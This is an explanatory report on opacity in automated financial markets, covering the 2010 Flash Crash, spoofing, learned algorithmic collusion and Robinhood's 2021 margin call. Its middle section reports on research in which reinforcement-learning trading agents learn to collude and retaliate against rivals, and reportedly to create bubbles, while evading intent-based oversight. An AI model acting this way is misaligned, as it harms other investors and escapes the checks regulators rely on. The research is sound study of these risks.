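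For the Market Makers β₀ was negative, as expected of traders who buy when others are eager to sell. For the High Frequency Traders it was positive, and they were good at trading just before the price moved. Over the three days before the crash, they normally did 34% of the buying that used up sell orders already waiting at the best price, but they did 58% of it for the last 100 contracts before that price rose. The researchers call this pattern consistent with "quote sniping", in which a fast trader takes a slower trader's out-of-date offer before the slower trader can change it.

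Next they tested whether these relationships changed while the E-mini was falling. The Market Makers' behaviour changed, but for the High Frequency Traders only one of the price coefficients differed significantly, and a joint test showed no significant change. This is evidence against the idea that these firms panicked and abandoned their usual strategies, though the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, which is too short to rule out a change.

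The usual strategies of the High Frequency Traders and Market Makers were no help against so large a sale. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. As the price fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Other traders, probably mostly arbitrageurs, bought most of the difference. Shortly before the halt, the High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

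An earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The later version puts more emphasis on their unchanged behaviour. These findings can both be true, because a firm that always sells when its holdings reach a certain size does no damage on a normal day, when there are buyers. On 6 May the same behaviour added sales to a market with almost no buyers left.

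The study's 16 accounts may not represent all high-frequency trading, and its records show only completed trades, not cancelled orders. The researchers also did not claim that their equation separates cause from effect, because holdings and prices influence each other.

### Disputes over the cause

CFTC commissioner Chilton said of the official findings, in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), that "there was no one culprit". Almost six years later, people were still arguing about what had happened, according to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*. Opacity is one reason, because outside analysts cannot see the specifications of the algorithms that were trading that day and have to infer what the programs did from their orders and trades.

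The data company Nanex disputed the official account of the big seller, arguing that its program never sent "marketable" orders, which can trade at once with someone already waiting. If so, the program waited for buyers and is less likely to have driven the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who examined the seller's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. doc.surf's *2010 flash crash* summarises Nanex's other theory, that high-frequency firms had overloaded the exchanges with batches of orders that could not trade. This could have made the crash worse without starting it.

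Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more emphasis on how American trading is split among many exchanges and other venues. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned across these venues. If the E-mini is cheaper than SPY, they buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes. When they stop, a seller on one exchange has to rely on the buyers there. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different venues diverged just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. At the worst point, sellers were offering E-minis for more than 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY.

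Under this theory, the big seller was a victim of the crash as well as a possible cause. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling into a cut-off market cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the order. They call their evidence that broken arbitrage contributed to the crash "suggestive", which seems fair because arbitrageurs may have withdrawn when prices were already moving too fast to trust. In that case, the gaps between venues were an early symptom of the crash.

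### Navinder Sarao and the question of intent

In April 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in west London, of *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade with them. A large false order to sell makes the supply look bigger than it is, so other traders lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's program had put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the steep fall. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

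An IHS Markit commentary published soon after the arrest compared Sarao to a "looter" during a blackout, someone who had probably made things worse and deserved punishment but could not have caused so large a fall alone. The comparison isn't quite right, because a looter arrives after the lights go out and Sarao's program was running before the crash. The program may have helped reduce the number of buyers, but the mutual fund's order was about 20 times as large, and its sales were real. Sarao had also used similar tactics on other days without a crash, so his false orders can at most be part of the explanation.

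The case changes the answer to whether anyone intended the outcome. Sarao meant to mislead other traders about how much selling was coming, and his method worked only because they could not tell false orders from real ones. That is different from intending a market collapse, and nothing suggests that the mutual fund or the high-frequency firms intended one either.

### Whether publishing the rules would have helped

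A trading firm's program places orders based on market prices and other orders, which come partly from other firms' programs. What the market does therefore depends on all the programs together. A firm can understand its own program completely and still be unable to predict what will happen when it runs alongside the others.

Publishing a high-frequency trader's rule would probably have revealed nothing alarming, since it is ordinary prudence to sell when holdings get too large and to pause when prices look wrong. Publishing the big seller's rule might have made the fall worse, because other traders, knowing that the program would keep selling at any price, could have sold first and bought back more cheaply. It might instead have softened the fall, because investors who learned that the sale was a hedge, and not a response to some new disaster, might have started buying sooner. No spoofer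 would voluntarily publish a rule like Sarao's, because false orders fool nobody once people know they are false.

The E-mini market was already quite transparent. The CME showed everyone the prices and quantities of orders within ten price steps of the last trade, along with every completed trade, though not the traders' names. Traders could watch the buy orders disappear, but they could not tell whether the sellers were acting on information or only following their programs.

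Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, use the Flash Crash to argue that automated systems can each behave as designed while their combined effect destabilises a market. They want firms to watch for "crowding", the risk that many of them are making similar trades without knowing it. In their simulation of two trading agents, crowding raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data were synthetic, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of its size in real markets. A regulator with every firm's trading rules could in principle run a larger simulation, but it would need to keep up with thousands of traders who change their programs, some of which learn.

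Yueshen makes a more modest suggestion that requires no disclosure of rules. A public measure of the price gaps between venues might warn investors three to ten minutes before a crash. It might also produce many false alarms, and investors who withdrew at each one would reduce liquidity.

The mutual fund was still at fault for how it sold its contracts, because it seems to have been careless with a rule it knew. The rule plainly had no price limit, and the fund could have asked what would happen if the price fell sharply without knowing how other firms' programs worked. According to the staff report, the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in a similar program, using manual and automated trading that took account of price and time. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes. A price limit might not have prevented every part of the crash,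 but it would have stopped the program from selling into a market with almost no buyers.

### Trading pauses since 2010

The stock market already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a very large fall, but the Dow's 9.16% drop was too small to trigger them. The SEC told Congress that within two weeks of the crash the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for individual S&P 500 stocks whose prices moved too sharply. That November the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes.

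A system called limit up/limit down later replaced the pauses for individual stocks. It sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Regulators also made the market-wide circuit breakers more sensitive, so the first halt now comes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. CME Group's *Understanding Velocity Logic* describes the exchange's safeguard for futures prices that move "too far, too fast".

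Like the loss limits that Knight lacked, these rules work even when nobody understands why prices are falling. The five-second pause in 2010 was far too short for staff to diagnose anything, but it interrupted the chain of automatic sales and gave buyers a chance to send orders. When one firm's system pauses, the market becomes thinner for everyone else, whereas a halt by the exchange stops buyers and sellers together. However, a halt protects only the markets it covers. Stop Logic paused the E-mini while shares went on trading, and IHS Markit thought in 2015 that the safeguards for shares, futures and options still needed better coordination.

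Liquidity can still fall quickly. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* reports that the number of E-mini orders waiting near the best price in mid-morning fell by about 27% in the week before the US tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, and by a further 68% by 7 April. An order of a given size would then have moved the price more than usual, and a program that monitored only trading volume could have failed to detect the danger.

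South Korea's circuit breakers had a harder test in July 2026. They halt trading for 20 minutes when the main share index, the KOSPI, falls 8%, and again at 15%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. On 28 July the exchange activated a "sidecar", a temporary restriction on program trading, but the index kept falling and reached the 8% limit that morning, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The next day the index fell more than 8% again, and trading stopped at 12:31 p.m. It was the eighth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

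The halts in Seoul worked as designed, but investors still had reasons to sell when trading resumed. Reports at the time mentioned worries about conflict in the Middle East, American interest rates and technology companies' spending on AI. In 2010, by contrast, prices fell mainly because there were briefly too few buyers, and they recovered within minutes of the E-mini halt.

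## Trading algorithms that learn to collude in simulations

In the Flash Crash, each firm could at least know the rule its own program followed. That is harder when a program finds its rule by trial and error, as in *reinforcement learning*. In simulations, programs trained this way have learned to compete less with one another, which raises their profits at other people's expense. Nobody told them to do this, and they could not communicate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, though some critics reject the name.

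### How a program learns its own rule

Most of the research uses a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face, called a state *s*, and a column for each action *a* it could take. Each cell holds an estimate, *Q(s, a)*, of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, including later profit. After each action the program updates one cell:

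new *Q(s, a)* = (1 − α) × *Q(s, a)* + α × [π + δ × max *Q(s′, a′)*]

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, *s′* is the next state, and max *Q(s′, a′)* is the highest estimate in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit today.

Suppose two shops each charge $10 for the same item and earn $5 a day. If δ is 0.95, a steady $5 a day is worth $100 in total. One shop's program tries a price of $9, an action whose estimate is also $100. It takes customers from the other shop and earns $8 that day. But the best estimate for the state that follows is only $90, because on earlier occasions the other shop responded with a price cut of its own. If α is 0.15, the new estimate for charging $9 is:

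0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 90) = 99.03

The estimate has fallen even though the price cut paid well that day. If the other figures stay the same, the estimate will keep falling towards $93.50 each time the program tries the cut, and the program will usually charge $10.

To fill in the table, the program has to try actions that look bad, so it sometimes chooses at random. Researchers reduce the share of random choices towards zero as training goes on. After that, the program takes whichever action has the highest estimate in the current state.

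Nobody writes that rule, although an engineer decides what the program can observe, which actions it can take and how it learns. The finished table also depends on what the other programs did during training. The engineer can print the table and still not understand it, because nothing in it shows that the figure of $90 reflects a rival's retaliation.

### Simulated price-setting

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave Q-learning programs control of prices at two simulated firms. Each program could choose from 15 prices and could observe both firms' prices from the previous period. That made 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 cells. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

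Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In this formula, π̄ is the average profit after training, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit the firms would make if they set prices together as a monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The retaliation made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not retaliate, set prices close to the competitive level. Collusion weakened as the number of firms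 rose, but Δ was still 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### A simulated financial market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ran a similar experiment on trading. Their market has four kinds of participant:

- **Informed speculators**, such as hedge funds, know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. Q-learning programs play this part, and the main experiments have two of them.
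- **Noise traders** buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash.
- **Information-insensitive investors** ignore news and buy more when the price is below its usual level. They could be pension funds or small investors who trade on price charts.
- **A market maker** sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It sets a price that keeps both its pricing errors and its own holdings small.

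Each asset lasts for one period, like an option about to expire. A speculator who knows that an asset is worth more than usual will want to buy it, but buying raises the price and so reduces the profit on every unit. Two speculators who both buy less can therefore earn more than two who compete.

For example, suppose an asset usually worth $100 is worth $112 today, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by $1. Leaving out the noise traders, the results would be:

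| | Units each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | $108 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | $106 | $18 |
| Only one holds back | 3 and 4.5 | $107.50 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

Dou and colleagues define collusion as trading in which profits are above the competitive level and each trader could earn more in the short run by doing something that costs the others money. The definition does not include agreement or intent.

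The programs colluded across a wide range of conditions. In a market with little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, Δ averaged about 0.75, but profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. The table's example shows why these figures differ so much, since even perfect collusion there raises profit by only 12.5%, from $16 to $18.

### Price triggers and learning bias

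In that low-noise market, the programs colluded through a *price-trigger strategy*. Each program could observe the previous period's price and the asset's true value in that period. If the price had moved a long way towards the true value, someone had probably traded heavily. The trained programs normally held back, but after such a move they both traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced their profits, and then held back again.

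Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. When the order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases. A random order from noise traders could therefore set off aggressive trading between programs that had both been holding back. The researchers then removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, and Δ dropped to zero, which is good evidence that the price trigger was producing the extra profit.

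When noise traders dominate the market, the price reveals too little about the other speculator for a trigger to work. The programs still earned more than competitive profits because of a bias in how they learned. A large order loses a lot of money if noise traders push the price in the same direction. The program then lowers its estimate for that action and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky profit has less lasting effect, because the program repeats the action and its estimate returns to a realistic level.

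Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so both programs gave up on them too readily, and each profited from the other's smaller orders. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily, it earned more in that period and the other did not retaliate. Dou and colleagues describe this as collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger kind as collusion through "artificial intelligence".

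With either mechanism, more collusion made the market work less well in three ways. Prices became less informative, because the speculators' orders, which carry the information, varied less relative to the noise. Liquidity, which the researchers measured by how much the market maker's holdings change when a noise trader's order arrives, fell. Prices were also further from true values. In the example above, holding back leaves the price $6 below the asset's true value instead of $4.

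In the low-noise market, each program earned an average profit of about 54 units per period at the expense of the information-insensitive investors, who lost about 108. Most of that loss was not due to collusion, since informed traders make money from uninformed ones even when they compete with each other. If collusion raised the programs' profits by 10%, the investors would have lost roughly 98 without it.

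### German petrol stations and newer trading agents

The first study of how pricing software affects competition in a real market, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), looked at German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted it or when, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that choose to adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers used adoption at the level of the station's headquarters, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

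In a 2020 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software had merely helped stations judge demand, a station with no competitor should have gained too, so this pattern suggests weaker competition. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, wrote only that adoption "may have softened competition". Researchers also cannot tell from higher margins whether the programs had learned to retaliate or were following a rule that someone wrote, such as "match the station across the road".

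*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that trading firms are now moving from reinforcement learning to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The paper points out that a market can reach sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent. Agents that run the same model may all make the same mistake. The learning bias in the simulations was a shared mistake that happened to be profitable.

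More capable programs might also coordinate in more harmful ways. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a 2026 follow-up by Dou in which the programs could plan ahead. In markets where many traders followed price trends, these programs learned to create bubbles and profit from them.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

One doubt concerns the length of training. At a typical setting, the price-setting programs took 850,000 periods to settle, or several years if a period lasted a few minutes. The trading programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one period per second.

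Firms can train programs before using them, and Dou and colleagues report that hedge funds often do so in simulated markets. But programs that have learned to collude with one partner do not automatically collude with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

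Newer methods also learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a method that can choose any price in a range instead of picking from a short list. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, but only 36% of simulations produced retaliation strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. Slow learning is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2020, but reliable collusion still seems harder to learn quickly.

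The programs in these experiments may also be more alike than those used by real firms, and Calvano and colleagues accept that coordination may be easier between programs of the same type. But real firms' programs may also be similar if the firms buy the same model or train on the same data. Collusive results are not limited to Q-learning, either. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers using neural networks settled on a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

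The simplicity of the simulated markets is a more serious problem. Real speculators do not know an asset's exact value, and they usually face more than one rival. Collusion weakened as Dou and colleagues increased the number of speculators from two to nine. The number that matters is how many traders have the same valuable information at the same time, which may be small even in a market with thousands of traders, such as the E-mini market at the time of the Flash Crash. The experiments show that this kind of collusion is possible but cannot show how common it is.

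### Whether it is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton paper's abstract describes collusion without "agreement, communication, or intent". This is a fair point about ordinary English, but it does not affect the finding that other investors get worse prices.

A better objection to counting the learning bias as collusion comes from Calvano and colleagues' definition, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it unprofitable to compete. The price-trigger programs had something close to such a scheme, but the programs with the learning bias did not. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may not count as collusion under this narrower definition, but reply that it is equally robust and does much the same damage to the market.

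The distinction matters for how long the damage would last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop programs that make gross errors. A firm whose program trades too little could earn more by trading more aggressively, and no rival would retaliate. In a very noisy market the firm might take a long time to notice, but competition should eventually correct the bias. A price-trigger strategy would be harder for competition to break up, because each firm loses by departing from it.

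### Agreement, intent and inspection

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers collusion in financial markets, but enforcement depends on evidence that firms communicated or shared an intention. Requiring this evidence made sense when only people could collude, because people find it very hard to keep prices high together without talking. The programs in these experiments leave no messages, and their operators may have asked only for profit, as any trading firm would.

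Rules against market abuse have a similar difficulty. An order counts as spoofing, for example, only if the trader intended to cancel it. A program that has learned to hold back places no false orders. It only buys less than it could have, which traders are ordinarily free to do. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that neither a review of intent nor firms' automated checks on individual trades can detect such coordination.

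Reading a pricing program's learned rule would not necessarily reveal collusion. Calvano and colleagues had complete access to their programs and knew what each would do in every possible state. They still found it hard to describe the strategies, which varied between training runs and lost their pattern when averaged. The researchers detected the retaliation by forcing a price cut. They suggest that competition authorities could do the same by demanding firms' pricing programs and testing them in a simulation of the industry. Because collusion depends on which programs are interacting, an authority would probably need the programs of all the firms involved.

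In *Winning at Any Cost*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021) hope to detect collusion as it develops. They trained three programs to play a version of rock paper scissors and found that the programs' choices passed through distinct stages, which a monitoring system might learn to recognise. This is only a starting point, because a three-player game is very different from a stock exchange.

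A forced-deviation test would not detect the learning bias, because the other program does not react to the deviation. An investigator would have to show that a bolder strategy would have earned more, which requires a good model of the market. Regulators could also make matters worse by acting on only one of the two mechanisms. Limiting what programs can remember would help prevent price-trigger strategies, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could strengthen the learning bias.

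A firm's response to better knowledge would also depend on what it discovered. It would want to correct the learning bias, which costs it money, but it would have a financial reason to leave a price-trigger strategy in place. If it did leave the strategy in place, it could no longer claim ignorance, and the harm to other investors would be intentional.

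## Margin calls in 2021 and forced closures on crypto exchanges in 2025

The programs in the collusion experiments followed rules that even the researchers found hard to describe, but published rules can also take people by surprise. On 28 January 2021, a published formula produced a $3 billion demand that the American stockbroker Robinhood had not expected and could not pay. On 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges closed some traders' profitable positions to cover other traders' losses. One of these exchanges, Hyperliquid, had published how it chose which positions to close.

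Someone who knows a rule can work out its outcome only if they also know the inputs. In both the 2021 margin calls and the 2025 forced closures, the inputs included other people's trades and changed by the minute.

### Margin and clearing houses

*Margin* is money or other collateral that a trader or broker hands over in advance in case they later fail to pay. Margin requirements allow trades as long as collateral is set aside for them, unlike the pre-trade limits that Knight lacked, which would have blocked orders.

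Share trades need margin because they take time to complete. In 2021 the two sides generally had two days to exchange the money and the shares (Congressional Research Service, 2021). A *clearing house* stands between them and guarantees that both get what they are owed. For American shares this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), part of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). Suppose a broker agrees to buy shares at $300 each but fails before paying, and by then the shares have fallen to $200. NSCC has to pay the seller $300 a share and can resell them for only $200. The broker's margin should cover the difference, and if it doesn't, NSCC can make its other members share the loss. Bodson (2021), then head of DTCC, told Congress that members must always meet margin calls within hours.

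The largest part of a broker's margin is usually the volatility charge, an estimate of how much its unsettled trades could lose over three days. NSCC (2026) gives the main formula in its current guide for members:

volatility charge = 1.104 × 2.327 × √3 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily change in the value of the broker's unsettled positions, a measure of how much that value usually swings. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the loss should exceed 2.327σ on only one day in a hundred. Multiplying by √3 extends the estimate from one day to three, and multiplying by 1.104 allows for extreme changes being more common than a normal distribution implies. The charge is therefore about 4.45σ.

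Recent days count for more in σ than earlier ones, and the latest day has about 3% of the total weight. If a broker has $100 million of unsettled purchases in a share that normally moves by 2% a day, the charge is about $9 million. If the price then moves by 50% in one day, the charge on a position of the same value rises to about $40 million, excluding the extra charges for concentrated portfolios. The formula squares each day's change, so a rise in the price of its customers' shares increases a broker's charge as much as an equal fall.

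Margin calls rise for many firms at once, and when cash is hardest to find. Clearing houses' initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion during the market turmoil of March 2020, according to a 2022 review by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO).

### NSCC's demand on Robinhood

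In January 2021, large numbers of small investors, encouraged by discussions on social media, bought shares in the video game retailer GameStop, the cinema chain AMC and several other companies that hedge funds had bet against. Many of them used Robinhood, which charged no commission. The fullest account of what happened inside Robinhood is a 2022 staff report for the House Financial Services Committee, based on more than 50 interviews and 95,000 pages of documents.

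| Time in New York, 28 January | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:11 a.m. | An automated notice from NSCC sets Robinhood's margin at about $3.7 billion. Robinhood has $696 million on deposit and must add about $3 billion by 10:00 |
| 6:30 to 7:30 a.m. | Robinhood starts to block purchases of the most volatile shares |
| About 8:15 a.m. | DTCC offers to cut one part of the demand from about $2.2 billion to less than $900 million |
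| 9:11 a.m. | A new notice removes that part entirely. Robinhood now owes $734 million, which it pays |
| 9:30 a.m. | The stock market opens |

The volatility charge made up about $1.3 billion of the first demand. Robinhood calculated that AMC accounted for about $850 million of this and GameStop for only $250 million. NSCC removed the excess capital premium, an extra charge for brokers whose trades are large relative to their own capital.

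The SEC (2023) sets out the formula that applied at the time. If *m* is the broker's ordinary margin, with a few components left out, and *k* is its capital, the premium is zero until *m* exceeds *k*. After that it is:

premium = (*m* − *k*) × *m* / *k*

A broker with capital of $500 million would have faced these demands:

| Ordinary margin, *m* | *m* / *k* | Premium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 0.8 | $0 | $400 million |
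| $600 million | 1.2 | $120 million | $720 million |
| $1,000 million | 2.0 | $1,000 million | $2,000 million |
| $1,500 million | 3.0 | $3,000 million | $4,500 million |

Once a broker's ordinary margin *m* exceeds its capital *k*, the total it owes is *m*² / *k*, so doubling the margin quadruples the total. The House report loosely describes the premium as rising exponentially. Robinhood's ordinary margin was about $1.4 billion and its total was $3.7 billion, which implies capital of a little over $500 million. Charles Schwab, a much older broker, had a requirement of about $1.1 billion that day and spare capital of $3.1 billion, so it owed no premium.

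If Robinhood had missed the 10:00 deadline, NSCC could have stopped clearing its trades and sold off its unsettled positions, as it did with Lehman Brothers in 2008. Robinhood's cash peaked at about $1.44 billion that morning, and the committee's staff concluded that the company would have defaulted without the waiver.

### Whether Robinhood could have foreseen it

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told Congress that the day's events were "unmodellable". SEC staff published a report on the episode in October 2021 (SEC, 2021). They gave Tenev some support in one sentence, writing that the volatility had tested markets "in a way that few could have anticipated" (quoted in Benzinga's *4 Key Takeaways From The SEC's 'Meme Stock' Report*, 2021). The Security Traders Association (2021), a trade body, was disappointed by what they wrote about clearing margin.

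The House report criticizes Robinhood much more strongly. NSCC's formula was public, but Robinhood's models left out the premium. On the evening before the demand, the firm's head of data science told colleagues that NSCC's charges were a "black box" to him. He later confirmed that updating the models was fairly easy, because Robinhood kept them in Excel. Staff first used the public formula on 28 January, after the demand arrived, and did not model the premium regularly until late May.

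These two accounts are compatible. Few people could have known at the start of January how wildly GameStop would trade, but by the evening of 27 January Robinhood knew the inputs well enough to calculate the premium. Jim Swartwout, who ran its clearing business, told the committee that the firm had anticipated the ordinary charges of about $1.4 billion and prepared for them. Robinhood could have worked out the premium in a minute from that figure and its own capital, but it had not read the rule.

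Robinhood's stress tests did not help either. In mid-January it ran a test that doubled its end-of-December margin of about $73 million. The industry regulator FINRA had suggested doubling the year's highest figure, which would have given about $600 million. The House report suggests that this might have prompted Robinhood to raise more capital. But $600 million is still less than a sixth of the actual demand, and this kind of test cannot reveal a charge that starts only when margin exceeds capital.

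Knowing earlier would probably have reduced the harm. Two days after the demand, Robinhood was seeking $3.5 billion from investors. A treasury manager had urged colleagues to run the margin models on Sunday 24 January. If those models had included the premium, the firm could have sought money or slowed its growth several days sooner. Instead, staff were still discussing on Tuesday how to use the excitement to attract customers.

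The committee's staff found that other firms also generally had a limited understanding of how to calculate the premium. NSCC could have done more to inform them. It had put Robinhood on a list for closer monitoring in March 2020, but its practice was not to tell firms they were on it.

### A waiver that nobody could predict

According to Finadium, NSCC's software generated the premiums automatically from the formula. People then decided whether to collect them, a step the published rules covered in much less detail. The rules let NSCC reduce or waive a premium it considered unnecessary or inappropriate, but gave little guidance on when it would do so.

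On 28 January NSCC waived all the premiums, which came to $9.7 billion for six firms, because its risk managers feared that collecting them could make several brokers default together. Robinhood's executives said that nobody at NSCC told them the precise reason. Even an executive who had memorised the formula could not have known at 5:11 a.m. whether the firm would survive the morning.

Between January 2019 and February 2021, NSCC calculated 307 premiums. It collected 78% of them in full, reduced about 10% and waived about 12%, and it was more likely to waive them on days when they were largest. The broker Instinet faced daily premiums totaling $67 billion over the period and paid about a quarter of that. NSCC officials believed that at least one member had decided to accept the risk of these charges because it thought they were manageable or likely to be waived.

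The usual argument for keeping some discretion secret is that firms that can count on a waiver have less reason to hold enough capital. Secrecy did not work here, because members that often faced the premium could learn the pattern of waivers from experience, while Robinhood, which had rarely faced it, could not. *Risk.net*'s article *Games of hazard* (2021) argued that the waiver set a bad precedent.

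### What Robinhood's customers were told

A customer who knew the formula still could not have predicted the result, because it depended on Robinhood's capital and all its customers' unsettled trades, neither of which customers could see. They found out when the app stopped letting them buy.

Robinhood blocked purchases of 13 shares, including GameStop and AMC, and allowed customers only to sell. The block limited the firm's margin requirement, because new purchases would have added to its unsettled positions, but it also removed part of the demand for shares that customers already held. Robinhood staff had worried beforehand that a block could make some prices crash, since their customers accounted for more than 10% of the market. GameStop fell by 44.3% that day, according to a separate memo from the House Financial Services Committee. The block can explain only part of the fall, because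 other brokers also restricted trading and the price had been extraordinarily high. Robinhood lifted its last restrictions on 4 February, according to Shorter's *GameStop-Related Market Volatility*.

Many customers suspected that Robinhood had stopped them from buying in order to rescue the hedge funds, and that it had done so because Citadel Securities, a trading firm that paid Robinhood for its customers' orders, wanted it to. Citadel Securities' sister hedge fund had just put money into Melvin Capital, one of the funds losing heavily on GameStop. Robinhood and Citadel Securities did have a tense conversation on the evening of 27 January, but they were arguing about the payments for customers' orders. Under Robinhood's unusual formula, those payments had reached about 60 times the previous week's level on GameStop. The timing also counts against the customers' theory, because Robinhood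 decided on the block within about two hours of receiving NSCC's demand.

Robinhood made the true explanation harder to find. While staff were preparing the first, milder limits on 27 January, a product manager asked what reason they could give customers. A colleague answered that the real reason was the risk to the firm, but "we shouldn't expose that." On the evening of the 28th, Tenev said on television that there was no liquidity problem, although Swartwout had texted a colleague that morning about a "huge liquidity issue". Customers who believed Tenev had to look for another motive, and the available one was collusion with hedge funds.

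Robinhood and its customers were ignorant for different reasons. Robinhood had neglected a public document, while its customers faced deliberate secrecy, the first of Burrell's three causes of opacity. Telling customers the truth would not have let them buy GameStop, but it would have spared them a false explanation and might have led some to move to a better-capitalised broker. Robinhood intended to block purchases and hide the reason, but nothing suggests that it intended its customers to lose money.

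### Changes to the charge, and the 2025 proposals

NSCC proposed a new version of the premium in 2022, and the SEC approved it in February 2023. The main changes were:

- *m* is now the volatility charge alone, which members can estimate with an online calculator.
- *k* is now a broker's net capital, a larger figure than the one NSCC used before.
- The multiplier *m* / *k* cannot exceed 2.

With the same inputs, the cap would cut the premium in the last row of the earlier table from $3 billion to $2 billion. NSCC tested the new version on the period from June 2020 to December 2021 and found that it would have produced 122 premiums worth $17.4 billion, instead of 347 worth $51.3 billion.

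Capping the premium would probably not have saved Robinhood. With a volatility charge of $1.3 billion and capital of about $540 million, the capped premium would have been around $1.5 billion. Using net capital would have lowered the premium somewhat, but Robinhood would still have needed roughly $300 million more capital to meet the demand with the cash it had.

NSCC originally planned to give up its power to waive the premium but decided to keep it for extreme market conditions and similar unexpected events. One reason, published by the SEC (2022), was that a sudden rise in volatility could trigger a premium even for a member whose capital was not the main problem. NSCC must now consider specified information and follow a set approval process before it waives a premium. This is more predictable, but a broker in Robinhood's position would still have to wait to hear whether NSCC had waived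 the premium. The SEC has also approved higher minimum capital for NSCC's members, which addresses the cause more directly.

In January 2025 the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO made ten proposals about margin at clearing houses. They want clearing houses to offer simulation tools, so that members and their clients can estimate the margin on a portfolio under different market conditions, including those of past crises. They also want clearing houses to publish more about how strongly their models react to volatility and when staff may override a model. Under another proposal, brokers that connect clients to clearing houses would tell those clients more about the margin they charge, which can be higher than the clearing house's.

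The simulation tools are the most useful of these ideas because they address the inputs as well as the rule. A broker can't know tomorrow's prices, but it can calculate what it would owe if they doubled. The evidence for these tools comes partly from the experience of March 2020 and from what clearing houses and their users told the three bodies, which is weaker than evidence from a trial. Robinhood's case is a reason not to expect too much, since tools help only the firms that use them, and NSCC already offered its members a calculator for the volatility charge and a public formula for the premium before 2021.

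Margin calls can also now come sooner than a daily notice. NSCC checks members' positions every 15 minutes, and a member whose losses pass a threshold during the day has 60 minutes to pay. NSCC can lower the threshold when markets are volatile. It tells members when it does, but they can't know in advance when it will.

### How crypto exchanges close winning positions
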